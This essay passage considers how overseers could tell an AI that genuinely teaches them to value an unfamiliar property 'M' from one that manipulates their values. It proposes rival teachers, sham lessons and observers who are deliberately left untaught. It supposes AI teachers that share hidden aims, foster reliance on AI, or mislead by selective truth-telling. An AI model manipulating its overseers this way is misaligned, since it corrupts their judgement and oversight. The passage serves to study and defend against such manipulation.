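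Other lessons change what people care about. Someone who takes a course on wine may begin to notice and value differences they couldn't taste before, and may also stop enjoying the cheap bottles they used to like. A slaughterhouse worker may stop being disturbed by the killing because they learned that the animals suffer less than it seems, or because they got used to seeing it every day. Only the first would be a reason for other people to be less disturbed.

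Learning M could involve all these changes at once. Suppose overseers have to spend a year thinking in the AI's terms before they understand M. By the end, they might care about M because they have recognised something they always cared about, or because their teacher treated M as important all year. In either case, they would sincerely say that they now see why M matters.

It is also unclear whose judgement should decide between these explanations. Before the lessons, people can't tell whether M deserves their concern, because they don't understand it. Afterwards, they understand it, but the lessons may have distorted their judgement. Leaving the decision to people's better informed later selves doesn't avoid the problem, because those selves will have learned from somebody too. Refusing all lessons that might change people's values would be a poor solution, since many people are glad that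 education changed theirs.

### Telling improvement from manipulation

The easiest thing to test is whether people understand M. Learners could sort new computers into those with M and those without, or explain M to newcomers who then try the same sorting. People who have only picked up the teacher's opinions should do badly at this. However, someone can understand a subject perfectly and still absorb the teacher's values along with it.

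Rival teachers could help with that problem. Two AIs would teach separate groups, one rewarded for persuading people to ban computers with M and the other for persuading people to allow them. Suppose 30% of people favour a ban before the lessons. If support rises to 80% in the pro-ban AI's group and falls to 10% in the other group, the outcome depends mostly on the teacher. If support instead rises to 75% in the other group, that is much better evidence for a ban, because that group moved a long way against its teacher's efforts. The groups could then swap teachers. If people's views followed whichever AI had taught them last, that would be another sign of manipulation.

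Agreement between the groups would mean less if the teachers shared a flaw. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), the mathematician Najib Idrissi describes asking two or three AI models to find flaws in another model's argument. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. Two teachers trained on much the same data might both leave out the best objection to a ban. They might also share an aim unrelated to M, such as getting people to rely on AI teachers.

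If the groups disagreed, that wouldn't prove manipulation either, since people who understand M equally well could still honestly differ about how much it matters. They would at least learn where they disagree, and could look for a policy both groups can accept.

A sham lesson would test whether the teacher can make people care about anything. Researchers could toss a coin for each computer and assign a made-up property, M′, to those that get heads. An AI would then teach M′ as skilfully as it teaches M. Because the labels are random, the researchers would know there is nothing to learn without having to trust the AI. If people came to care about M′ as much as others care about M, the others' concern would be weak evidence that M matters. If they didn't, that would be more reassuring, but it couldn't rule out manipulation that works only when there is something real to exaggerate. Learners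 would have to consent in advance to lessons that might be fake.

Another warning sign would be a change in people's values that the lessons gave them no reason to make. People could answer familiar questions, such as when a doctor may overrule a patient, before and after learning about M. If they became much more willing to let experts decide for everyone, the teacher might have done more than explain M. An unexpected change would be a reason to investigate rather than proof that something went wrong, because some new ideas, such as equal rights for all people, do have wide consequences.

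People who never learn what M is can still judge how the AI teaches it. They can ask whether learners heard the strongest objections and could leave when they wanted, whether the AI used what it knew about each person's fears, and whether the lessons still worked on people who knew what the teacher was rewarded for. These leaf questions use ordinary words, and keeping some overseers untaught would ensure that someone could answer them from outside. But a teacher could do well on all of them and still mislead people by choosing which true things to teach. An untaught observer would have trouble noticing what was missing, and the learners would know only what the AI had told them.
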